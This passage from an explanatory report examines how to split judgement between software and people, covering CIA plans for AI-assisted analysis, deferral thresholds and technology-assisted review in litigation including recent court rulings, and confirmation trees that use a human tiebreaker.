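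(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 60%. A forecaster who says 60% scores 0.16 if Norvia attacks and 0.36 if it doesn't. One who says 90% scores 0.01 or 0.81. On average the accurate forecaster does better, with 0.24 against 0.33. But on this one question there is a 60% chance that the overconfident forecaster gets the better score. It would take about 50 separate questions of the same kind for the accurate one to come out ahead 98% of the time, and few analysts will see 50 possible invasions.

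An agency could test the software on past crises, giving it only the documents that analysts had at the time. However, the model's training data may include later accounts of how those crises ended. Testing on questions whose answers are not yet known avoids this problem. Forecasting tournaments do this with questions that have a deadline and a clear answer, and can compare people, software and the two together over hundreds of questions.

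A tournament tests only part of the work in the table, though. Somebody has already chosen the question, "Will Norvia attack by June?", so a forecaster who would never have thought to ask about Norvia loses no points. The score also doesn't measure whether the forecaster can explain which sources matter. If Norvia attacked, a report that gave 82% after counting one official twice would score better than one that gave the correct 60%.

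### Removing the analyst

Under full automation, software would run all eight steps and send its report straight to the policymaker. Suppose it gets each step right 97% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the report. If the mistakes are unrelated, about 78% of reports (0.97⁸) will be sound. An analyst who caught half the mistakes at every step, without adding new ones, would raise this to about 89%.

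The condition that she cause no errors is demanding. If she also spoiled 1% of the correct outputs, only 82% of reports would be sound. At about 1.5%, or one correct output in 65, her checks would stop helping. This is the benefits officer's break-even rule, applied at each of the eight steps. It suggests that the analyst should concentrate on the steps where she knows something the software doesn't, such as why the defence official is talking to the CIA, and leave most of the translations alone.

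The 78% may be too high for the automated version's weakest cases, because mistakes at different steps are often related. If one model translates the call, drafts the report and reviews the draft, a misreading of "operation" will probably survive all three steps. A second model from another company could review the draft, although it may have been trained on much of the same text.

ODNI's rules favour the augmented version. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, holds intelligence staff responsible and accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI. Staff must be able to review, challenge, reject or replace an AI system's recommendations. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless secrecy or security prevents it. Agencies must also keep data traceable from the system's inputs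 to its outputs as far as practicable. Analysts need this trace because it is hard to challenge a finding without knowing which messages it came from.

These rules may change. Directive 505 takes its minimum practices for managing risk from NSM-25, a Biden administration memorandum that President Trump rescinded and replaced in June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and a burden on adoption. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that officials had 90 days to issue new policies on governing AI in national security systems, and that agencies then had to update their own guidance. The clauses on staff responsibility don't mention NSM-25, so a new version of the directive could keep them.

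### The CIA's AI coworkers

At the SCSP conference on 9 April 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. He described plans to put AI "coworkers" into the agency's analytic platforms to flag trends, help draft key judgements, edit text and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Within a decade, officers would manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency plans to put coworkers into every analytic platform within two years.

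Ellis also announced that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, but accounts differ on the human role. Semafor states that no human was involved in writing it. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing the news outlet Politico, calls it fully autonomous. SCSP, which hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted". The difference matters because an analyst who chose the question, selected the sources and approved the text would have done much of the work in the table without writing any of the report. Neither Defense One nor Semafor names the report's subject or describes how anyone checked it, so the announcement shows what the CIA is willing to try but gives little evidence of the report's quality.

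Ellis said the coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts", and The Decoder reports that people will keep the important decisions. But key judgements are the conclusions policymakers read first. An analyst who receives a draft saying Norvia will likely attack is in the same position as the benefits officer with a drafted refusal. If the CIA required her to record her own judgement and her main reasons before opening the draft, she would at least know when it had changed her mind.

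Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive who spoke at the same conference, suggested a different safeguard. He wanted a human in the loop so that analysts could experiment widely without showing policymakers unrefined output. That would catch embarrassing drafts, though it depends on the analyst having time to refine them.

The CIA's leadership has since put more emphasis on speed. In CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), a speech given on 30 June, the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said it could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists. It would instead take "smart risks" and correct course as it went. He said that buying and approving new technology had often taken three years or more, but that the agency had now made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months. Ratcliffe also said that "only people can decide which path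 to follow", which leaves open how much software may shape the options before people choose.

### The argument over speed

Contributors to *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, disagree about how far to take this. Grunspan and colleagues go furthest, and want to replace the intelligence cycle with a continuous exchange in which collection, analysis and delivery happen at the same time. They set out three phases. In the first, AI automates repetitive work while officers check its output. In the second, it becomes a collaborator, and officers guide the hypotheses. In the third, it acts as a strategic partner that monitors world events and finds opportunities to influence adversaries, while people concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions.

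A team that runs all the steps in parallel can respond to a new idea faster. If an analyst realises on Tuesday that Norvia might be bluffing, the team can request new photographs that afternoon and filter the old messages again. In a strict sequence, the new hypothesis might wait for the next report. But people also use the boundaries between steps to check the work. Grunspan and colleagues expect AI to "synthesize new data to fill gaps", and if that data enters the same stream as the intercepts, an analyst will struggle to separate information from assumption as Directive 203 requires. They acknowledge that their proposals depend on substantial advances in AI, and they report no trial of such a team.

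Another problem with their plan is that, in the final phase, teams would both assess adversaries and help to shape what those adversaries do. Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, argues that this could make it hard to tell analysis from advocacy. If a team spent a month trying to deter Norvia and then reported that an attack had become unlikely, it would be judging its own success. Directive 203 bars assessments that favour a particular policy. Using separate teams for analysis and influence would be a simple way to comply, though it would lose some of the plan's speed.

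Still, the argument for speed is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Even an imperfect filter can help, because analysts can seldom read everything themselves. An analyst who read 545 of the 50,000 Norvian messages at random would find, on average, about 0.5 relevant messages, while the filter found 45. A real analyst would choose better than at random, but would have to choose extraordinarily well to match the filter. Directive 203 also requires timeliness, and even a flawless report on Norvia is useless if it arrives after the attack. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that without radical change the intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they realize it. At the SCSP conference, an intelligence officer from the US military's Indo-Pacific Command said that failing to adopt AI was riskier than adopting it.

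These arguments work best for the early steps, where the volume is greatest and a wrong translation is often easy to check. Speeding up those steps then creates pressure to speed up the later ones. Suppose a report takes 100 hours, with 60 for translation and filtering and 40 for judgement, drafting and review. If software makes the first part twenty times faster, the whole job takes 43 hours. Further improvements to translation and filtering can save at most three more hours, so anyone who wants a faster report has to take the time from judgement. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance* similarly argues that the constraint has moved from capability to tradecraft, including how well analysts set priorities and apply judgement at speed.

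In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that platforms which reward speed and legibility gradually make it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or to hold back from a conclusion, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. An analyst who writes "we do not know yet" about Norvia produces nothing that a dashboard can count. Edmondson recommends that analysts choose their stance explicitly. This seems sensible, but it would be easier to do if managers also stopped measuring output by the number of reports.

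In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers can't watch Norvia's cabinet meetings or inspect its missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them. On this view, an analyst who gives a step to software is delegating work that policymakers have already delegated to her. A policymaker may readily accept this for translation but still want to know who decided that the bluff was not worth mentioning.

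More software could make that easier to find out. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that a finished report omits the most important parts of the analyst's work, such as the hypotheses she considered and the source biases she weighed. AI tools could record each step as she works, in a log that others can search and audit. The log would have to show what she and the software did, not reasons that a program composed afterwards. A reviewer with an accurate log could see that the bluff was missing from the list on Monday, two days before the blood reports arrived.

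## Sorting cases between software and people: document review in litigation

Deferral assigns each case to either software or a person, so people see only some of the cases. By contrast, an intelligence analyst who leaves translation to software still works on every report. Litigation lawyers have used something like deferral to sort documents for more than a decade. During discovery, when each side in a US lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, a large company may have to search millions of emails, more than its lawyers can read.

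### A cost rule for deferral

Suppose customers sue Halden, a fictional pump manufacturer, over cracked valves, and its lawyers must decide which documents are relevant. For each document, let c be the software's calibrated confidence in its answer, L the cost of a wrong answer, h the cost of having a lawyer read the document, and e the lawyer's error rate.

If the software decides, it is wrong with probability 1 − c, so the expected cost is (1 − c)L. If a lawyer decides, Halden pays h whatever happens, and her possible errors add eL on average. The software should therefore decide when

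(1 − c)L < h + eL

which rearranges to

c > 1 − e − h/L

With L = $1,000, h = $20 and e = 0.05, the threshold is 93% confidence, where the software's answer and the lawyer's each cost $70 on average. At 98% confidence, the software's answer costs $20 and the lawyer's still costs $70. At 80%, the software's answer costs $200, so the lawyer should read the document.

Higher stakes raise the threshold only slightly. If a wrong answer costs $100,000, the threshold rises to just under 0.95. It can never exceed 1 − e, the lawyer's accuracy, because passing a case to a lawyer who is more likely than the software to be wrong doesn't reduce the expected cost, however expensive a mistake is. Low stakes have a larger effect. If a wrong answer costs $100, the threshold falls to 0.75.

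For simplicity, the rule treats the software as free. If the software costs s per document, h − s replaces h. In Robinson's *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both services put generative AI review in a lower price band than on-site attorney review. The rule also assumes that the lawyer's answer replaces the software's, so it leaves out cases where she reviews the software's answer and wrongly overrides it. Banks use similar logic when they sort fraud alerts by score.

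### Learning whom to ask

A single error rate is crude, because Halden's lawyer might misjudge 2% of contracts but 20% of engineering reports. The threshold should then be 0.96 for contracts and 0.78 for engineering reports. Learned deferral estimates such differences from data. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier that predicts the answer and a "rejector" that chooses between that prediction and the expert. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the choice depends on whether the classifier or the expert is more likely to be right on each case.

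*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) argues that software that can defer to a person should learn to cover that person's weaknesses instead of minimising its own average error. Suppose half of Halden's documents are contracts and half are engineering reports. On its own, a generalist program that gets 90% of both right is more accurate than a specialist that gets 97% of the engineering reports right but only 60% of the contracts. But if the lawyer takes all the contracts and gets 98% of them right, overall accuracy is 97.5% with the specialist and 94% with the generalist.

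Mozannar and Sontag point out that the expert may also have information the model lacks. Halden's lawyer may know from a phone call that "the Bergen issue" means cracked valves. The rejector has to estimate when such knowledge matters, even though it doesn't have that knowledge itself. The standard method also assumes that the expert's skill never changes, but lawyers learn a case, get tired and leave.

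When there are several experts, the software must also choose among them. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) reports an image-labelling test in which a learned method chose more accurate experts than a baseline did. The baseline used the classifier when its confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise picked an expert at random. However, the researchers gave the experts artificial weak spots, which probably made their differences easier to learn than those between real lawyers.

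### What breaks the rule

The calculation is accurate only if c is the real chance that the answer is right. If the software reports 95% confidence on documents where it is right only 85% of the time, the rule assigns them to the software at an expected cost of $150 each, although a lawyer would cost $70. Developers can often correct this by comparing the software's stated confidence with its results on documents whose correct answers they know.

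Good calibration isn't enough for sorting documents, though. Software that reports 66% confidence on every document, and is right on 66% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but lawyers can't use its scores to sort the documents. Sorting also requires what Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They note that improving it usually requires changing the model or its training.

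Calibration is an average, so it can hide poor accuracy on unfamiliar cases. Suppose the software reports 95% confidence on each of 10,000 documents, of which 9,500 are emails and 500 are chat messages full of slang. If it is right on 97% of the emails and 57% of the chats, it is right on 95% overall. The lawyers would conclude that the software is well calibrated and leave all the chats to it.

Unequal error costs can change the answer completely. Privileged documents, such as confidential requests for legal advice, are ones that Halden may withhold. Suppose that handing one over by mistake costs $50,000, while wrongly withholding an ordinary document costs $200. The software is 97% confident that an email is not privileged. If it decides, the expected cost is 0.03 × $50,000, or $1,500. If a lawyer who makes 5% errors in each direction reads the email, the expected cost is

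$20 + (0.03 × 0.05 × $50,000) + (0.97 × 0.05 × $200) ≈ $105

The simple rule with L = $50,000 would have left this email to the software, because it assumes every mistake by the lawyer costs $50,000, when most would cost little. With separate costs, the software would need about 99.94% confidence before releasing the email unread.

Finally, deferral changes which documents the reviewer sees. Halden may have measured its lawyer's 5% error rate on a random mix of documents, but under deferral she gets only those on which the software has low confidence. If she gets 20% of these wrong, her review costs $220 per document and the right threshold is 0.78. For documents with confidence between 0.78 and 0.93, her review would cost Halden more than the software's expected mistakes. Halden should measure her error rate on the deferred documents, which also take longer to read.

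### Confidence in practice

Li and Steyvers tested how much the quality of confidence scores matters. They showed 110 people three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was most common. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence score, and could then change their own answer. Each person completed 100 trials with one of five versions of the AI. The table gives the AUC for each version, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores don't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

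| AI accuracy | AUC of AI confidence | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Better confidence scores raised joint human-AI accuracy from 67% to 78%, even though the AI's answers did not improve. An AI that was right only 55% of the time but had excellent confidence scores helped people more than three of the more accurate versions did. The 78% results also show synergy, which is absent from most experiments.

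Lawyers may not gain as much, because reviewers of legal documents rarely get the feedback that participants had. Participants learned the right answer after every animation, so they could work out what the scores meant. They also judged every animation, so the experiment doesn't cover a reviewer who sees only hard cases. In Li and Steyvers' theoretical model, a person should follow the AI once its chance of being right exceeds their own, which is the cost rule with h = 0.

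A language model can also defer by declining to answer, and the leading models vary widely in how often they do. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions in six domains, including law, for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right. The lowest rate in the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but those figures aren't directly comparable with the current ones because the firm has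 since removed questions that had become too easy.

These rates are shares of the questions a model doesn't get right. If a model gets 750 of 1,000 questions right, a rate of 59% means about 148 wrong answers, and a rate of 4% means 10. Higher accuracy doesn't make a model better at declining to answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the model answers about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right.

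The test measures recall of facts from memory, whereas a model reviewing documents is given the text, so Halden's lawyers can't use these rates as error rates for document review. But they would be unwise to rely on a model to decide which documents to pass to a person without first testing it on their own documents.

### Technology-assisted review step by step

Lawyers mostly use ranking instead. In technology-assisted review (TAR), software learns from lawyers' decisions on some documents and ranks the others. Suppose Halden has 90,000 documents to search.

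1. A senior lawyer reads the other side's requests and defines what counts as relevant, or "responsive". The team then codes a first batch of documents as relevant or not.
2. The software learns from this coding and ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant.
3. Reviewers read from the top of the list. In a version known as continuous active learning, the software updates the ranking as they work.
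4. Relevant documents become rarer, and the senior lawyer stops the review at a cut-off. Here the team has read 10,000 documents and found 3,680 relevant ones. The other 80,000 go into the discard pile unread.
5. A reviewer reads a random sample of the discard pile to estimate how many relevant documents the team missed.
6. Lawyers check the relevant documents for privilege and hand over the rest.

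The cut-off serves the same purpose as the confidence threshold. With the costs used earlier, Halden should stop once fewer than about 7 in 100 of the next documents are likely to be relevant, because the software is then at least 93% confident that each is irrelevant. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, similarly suggest judging whether more reading is worthwhile by the rate at which reviewers are still finding relevant documents.

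In this form of TAR, the software can leave a document in the discard pile without anyone reading it, but a person reads every document before it leaves the company.

### Testing the discard pile

Suppose the reviewer samples 1,500 of the 80,000 discarded documents and finds 6 relevant ones. The rate of relevant documents in the discard pile, known as elusion, is then about 0.4%, which gives

missed documents ≈ (6 / 1,500) × 80,000 = 320

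Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review found:

recall = 3,680 / (3,680 + 320) = 92%

Six relevant documents are too few for a precise estimate. An exact 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.15% to 0.87%, or roughly 120 to 700 missed documents, so recall could be anywhere from 84% to 97%. If the reviewer sampled 6,000 documents and found 24 relevant ones, the recall estimate would still be 92%, but the interval would narrow to about 89% to 95%. At $20 a document, the extra reading would cost $90,000.

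A larger sample of the discard pile wouldn't reveal mistakes made elsewhere. Halden's reviewers rejected 6,320 of the 10,000 documents they read. If 5% of those rejections were wrong, the team missed another 316 relevant documents and actual recall was about 85%. Keyword searches before the review can cause a similar problem. If they caught only 80% of Halden's relevant documents, a review with 92% recall would find about 74% of the total.

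The law firm Redgrave LLP found this weakness in a 2026 comparison of review methods. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that a human team sampled its own discard pile and estimated that it had found 100% of the relevant documents. A random sample of the whole collection gave an estimate of 64%. Reviewers had marked relevant documents as irrelevant, and the software learned from those mistakes. To catch such errors, the sample has to include documents that people rejected.

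### Review by language models

Redgrave compared that human team, which used Relativity's older machine-learning tool, with Relativity aiR. This generative AI tool applies written instructions to each document and needs no training set. The collection contained 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. Keeling calls the documents deliberately difficult in *Results Are In*, a summary on the website of the company that sells aiR. To create the answer key, one expert coded a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant.

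aiR had 88% recall (95% confidence interval 78% to 94%), against 64% (52% to 75%) for the human team. Its precision, the share of selected documents that were relevant, was lower, at 29% against 39%. In the sample, this corresponds to selecting 224 documents to find 64 relevant ones, against 120 to find 47. Cameron reports that the aiR review took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while the other took 24 people 1,123 hours.

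Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and argue that the two recall figures are not comparable. aiR's selections were final, but junior lawyers could reject documents that the older tool had selected. When the junior lawyers made the final decision in both reviews, recall was 64% with the older tool and 59.5% with aiR. When the software's selections were final in both, recall was 97% with the older tool and 88% with aiR. The older tool's 97% is less impressive because the tool had selected 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection. Even so, most of the gap between the reported recall figures came from the difference in who made the final decision.

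Cormack and Grossman also tested their own method, which learned from just 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions and performed about as well as aiR. Coding 2,000 documents at the human team's pace would take roughly 50 to 65 hours, so much of the labour saving doesn't require a language model. Their method also lets lawyers choose any cut-off. aiR sorts documents into a few categories, so lawyers can't apply a threshold like 0.93. Cormack and Grossman found only two workable cut-offs for aiR and no principled way to choose between them.

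The answer key is uncertain too. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the junior lawyers considered relevant. In a further test cited by Cameron, the expert saw aiR's reasons on 151 documents he had marked irrelevant, and he changed 10 to relevant and 6 to borderline. No second expert checked whether aiR had corrected his mistakes or its fluent reasoning had misled him.

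Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested aiR on 1,600 documents from a client's past legal matter in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*. Measured against human coding, it reached 89% recall and 85% precision on relevance, but it had mixed results when sorting documents by legal issue. Together the two studies are good evidence that language models can match ordinary human review on relevance. However, they cover only two matters, and the opioid litigation was so widely publicised that the results may not apply to a dispute like Halden's.

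### What the courts have accepted

Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, wrote the first opinion approving TAR in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). He wrote that lawyers should seriously consider it in cases with large amounts of data where it might save significant fees. *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) and *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016) followed. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, these opinions made computer-assisted review first acceptable, then routine, then a choice for the party producing the documents.

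Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) stated that no authority had declared generative AI reasonable for deciding relevance. That changed on 30 June with *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California. LinkedIn planned to run 25 search strings on its employees' files and let aiR make the final relevance decisions on the resulting 204,444 documents, while people checked samples from each category. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026), which Peck co-wrote, calls the ruling the first federal decision to accept generative AI in this role. However, the plaintiffs never challenged letting the tool make the final decisions, so Judge Laurel Beeler didn't have to rule on that. The decision also doesn't bind other courts.

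The plaintiffs did object to LinkedIn applying search strings before the AI review. Beeler ruled that they should challenge particular strings if they thought them too narrow. She also refused to make LinkedIn run aiR on the complete files of 19 employees, which totaled several terabytes. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) explains that she applied existing TAR principles and created no separate rules for generative AI.

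The plaintiffs also asked for elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human reviewers. Beeler refused the request as "discovery on discovery", which requires evidence of a specific deficiency. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) presents this as the ordinary standard for any review method. The standard keeps lawsuits from turning into arguments about how each side searched its files. But only the producing party has the documents needed to measure elusion, so its opponents must find evidence of a deficiency without the figures most likely to reveal one.

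Parties can avoid this by agreeing on disclosure in advance. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) cites *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which the parties agreed to a protocol that treats generative AI as a separate category of review. The evidence from Redgrave suggests that such a protocol should require a sample of all documents withheld as irrelevant, including those that people rejected.

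An English tribunal has been more cautious. ComplexDiscovery reports that in *Gormsen v. Meta Platforms* (December 2025), the Competition Appeal Tribunal neither required nor banned AI-assisted review. The tribunal considered the technology acceptable as a supplement to human review, with rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle such a complex case.

### Who decides relevance and privilege

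Even when software makes the final decision on each document, people decide what counts as relevant. Halden's opponents write the requests, its lawyers interpret them, and a judge settles disputes about their scope. The lawyers then turn their interpretation into coded examples or a written prompt, and a badly worded prompt can exclude thousands of documents.

Rule 26(g) of the US federal rules also requires a lawyer to sign the response, certifying that a reasonable inquiry supports it, but has never required lawyers to read every document. ComplexDiscovery argues that when software reviews most of the documents, this inquiry must cover the prompt, the sampling and the validation records.

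Halden's lawyers likewise decide whether to claim privilege, and a judge rules if the other side objects. Software can flag emails to and from lawyers, but the claim may depend on whether somebody was asking for legal advice or merely copying a lawyer in. The order in *Schulte* doesn't describe LinkedIn's privilege review or suggest that AI could replace such a review. If Halden's lawyers read only the emails that software flagged as possibly privileged, they would never see the privileged ones it missed, each of which could cost $50,000.

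## Separate judgements with a human tiebreaker

Under deferral, each case gets one judgement, from either the software or a person. An agency could instead collect both judgements and bring in a second person only when they differ. *Confirmation trees* proposed this method in 2023, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) showed when it helps. At Dale's agency, it would work as follows.

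1. An officer and the software each judge the claim without seeing the other's answer.
2. If the answers match, the agency adopts that answer.
3. If they differ, a second officer judges the claim, and that answer is final.

### Accuracy and cost

Let pH be the chance that an officer is right and pM the chance that the software is right. Berger and colleagues start by assuming that all officers are equally accurate and that errors are independent, so one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The tree can then reach the right answer in three ways. The first officer and the software are both right, or only the first officer is right and the second officer agrees with her, or only the software is right and the second officer agrees with it. Adding these probabilities gives

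accuracy = pH·pM + pH(1 − pM)pH + (1 − pH)pM·pH

The first officer judges every claim, and the second judges only those where the answers differ. On a yes-or-no question, the answers match when both are right or both are wrong, so

expected human judgements = 2 − [pH·pM + (1 − pH)(1 − pM)]

If officers are right 70% of the time and the software 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time and needs an average of 1.38 human judgements per claim. A vote among three officers, in which the third judges only if the first two differ, is right 78.4% of the time and needs an average of 2.42 judgements.

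With 90% accurate software, the tree's accuracy rises to 86.8%, but the software alone would do better. The tree overturns the software only when two officers independently reach the opposite answer. Over 1,000 claims, that would correct 49 of the software's 100 wrong answers and spoil 81 of its 900 right ones. The tree beats the software only if

pM / (1 − pM) < (pH / (1 − pH))²

For officers who are 70% accurate, this means software that is less than about 84.5% accurate. For officers who are 80% accurate, the limit is about 94%.

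### Six tests on existing data

Berger and colleagues simulated the tree using six published datasets. They took answers that people had already given and applied the rule to every possible pair of people, with the machine's answer between the two human answers.

| Task | People | Cases | Machine | Gain over three-person vote, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal rearrest | 400 lay people | 1,000 | Two-factor statistical model | 2.3 |
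| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 111 lay people | 52 | Time-series model | 10.4 |
| ForecastBench | 500 lay people | 422 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 132 lay people | 54 | Neural network | 7.9 |
| Skin cancer, dermoscope images | 157 dermatologists | 100 | Neural network | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, other photographs | 145 dermatologists | 100 | Neural network | 8.5 |

The tree beat the three-person vote every time and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It even beat votes among 15 people. But it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six datasets, which fits the average results of human-AI experiments.

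In the rearrest data, each participant read 50 defendants' files, without information on race, and predicted whether police would arrest the person again within two years. Police did so in 47% of cases. The machine used only the defendant's age and number of earlier adult crimes, and was only slightly more accurate than the average participant. In theory, those are the conditions in which the tree has its best chance of beating both the machine and the vote, but it was still less accurate than the machine. This was also the only dataset in which people agreed with the machine slightly more than with each other, perhaps because they too looked mainly at age and criminal record. That agreement gave the tree its full 44% saving, but left the tiebreaker few chances to correct errors. The participants were not judges, so the result is weak evidence of how well a tree of judges would do.

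The two forecasting datasets cover geopolitical events. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, participants saw charts and news articles but no machine forecasts. Berger and colleagues chose the model that had performed best in the competition, which slightly favours the machine. Here people agreed with each other far more than with the machine, so a second and third person added little to the first, while the machine added a lot. The tree gained 10.4 points. The saving was the smallest of the six, at 28%, because people usually agreed and so rarely needed a third vote.

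ForecastBench had more questions and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that led the benchmark in March 2025 but is now far behind the best. For both datasets, the researchers converted each person's forecast to a yes or no at 50%, so 51% and 99% counted as the same answer. They converted the machine's forecasts too, but at whichever cut-off made the tree most accurate. On the Norvia question, such a tree would predict only that an attack will happen, but the policymaker needs to know whether the chance is 60% or 90%.

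### Correlated errors

The formulas overstate the tree's accuracy because people and machines tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 claims have misleading files, perhaps because the doctor's letter describes only good days. Officers are right on 80% of the ordinary claims and 30% of the misleading ones, while the software is right on 90% and 40%. Their overall accuracies are still 70% and 80%, but the tree now gets 79.4% of claims right instead of 82.6%, slightly below the software alone. A three-person vote gets 76%. Berger and colleagues found the same ranking in their data.

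Most of the harm comes from claims where the first officer and the software agree on a wrong answer. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 6% of claims. In this example both are wrong on 10%, and the tree accepts all of those answers without consulting the tiebreaker. When the correlations are high both among people and between people and the machine, Berger and colleagues find no combination of accuracies at which the tree beats both the machine and the vote.

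How much errors overlap depends on the task. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 lay people and four AI models to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The images showed things like damaged cars and spoiled food, like those people often submit as evidence in consumer and insurance disputes. The correlation between people's and models' correct answers was only 0.26 to 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even so, both groups were wrong on 15.2% of the images.

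On two sets of tasks, a person was a better source of a different opinion than a second AI model, though replacing the second officer with a model might save an agency money. In the experiment described above, the models' correlations with each other were 0.66 to 0.84. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fake images, compared with about 10% expected for independent models of the same accuracy. Shi and colleagues found a smaller difference on AI safety tasks, where the correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and a model and 0.60 for two models.

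Forecasting looks less promising. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) report a correlation of 0.96 between human and AI errors on ForecastBench. Some of this is probably unavoidable, since a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. They prove that a person can safely gain from an AI of uncertain quality when the correlation is negative. They also tried prompts that told the model to look for what others had missed or to argue the contrary. These often reduced the correlation, but made it negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

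### Choosing which mistakes to make

Most classifiers produce a probability, and someone sets the threshold above which it counts as a yes. In the tree, that threshold changes how many people must agree. Suppose an officer approves 70% of valid claims and 30% of invalid ones.

| Software's setting | Valid claims paid | Invalid claims paid |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 49% | 9% |
| Approves 80% of valid and 20% of invalid claims | 82.6% | 17.4% |
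| Approves 95% of valid and 50% of invalid claims | 88.9% | 30% |
| Approves everything | 91% | 51% |

Dale needs both officers to approve her claim at the strictest setting, but only one at the most lenient. By moving the threshold between these settings, the agency can trade false negatives (refusing valid claims) against false positives (paying invalid ones) without retraining its officers. Berger and colleagues found that, in every dataset, at least one threshold gave fewer errors of both kinds than the three-person vote. But setting the threshold is a policy choice, even if it looks technical, because it determines how much doubt is resolved in the claimant's favour.

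### Does the design guarantee human agency?

Berger and colleagues write that the tree "inherently guarantees human agency and accountability", because at least one person approves every result. That approval guarantees people formal authority, but not necessarily real authority.

If the two officers would agree on Dale's claim, their answer stands regardless of the software's. If they would disagree, the software determines the result, even when the agency never asks the second officer. The case closes if the software matches the first officer, and if it matches the second, she breaks the tie with that same answer. Two officers who are each right 70% of the time differ on 42% of claims, so the software determines the result in that share of claims, although a person has endorsed every result.

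The guarantee also depends on the first officer judging alone. Suppose she sees the software's answer first and copies it on half of the files. If the software is 80% accurate and errors are otherwise independent, the share of claims on which both are wrong rises from 6% to 13%. Disagreements fall from 38% to 19%, and the agency needs only 1.19 human judgements per claim, so a manager would see faster decisions and fewer disputes. If the officer copied every answer, the software would in effect decide every claim. The agency should therefore lock her answer before revealing the software's. It should also keep the software from summarising the file for her, because a slanted summary could influence her just as much.

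*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, suggests that this independence is worth protecting. Across 10 datasets, including another on rearrest, the tree was 0.2 to 6.6 points more accurate than people who received the AI's advice. Some of this gain presumably came from the extra person, who broke ties in 22% to 49% of cases.

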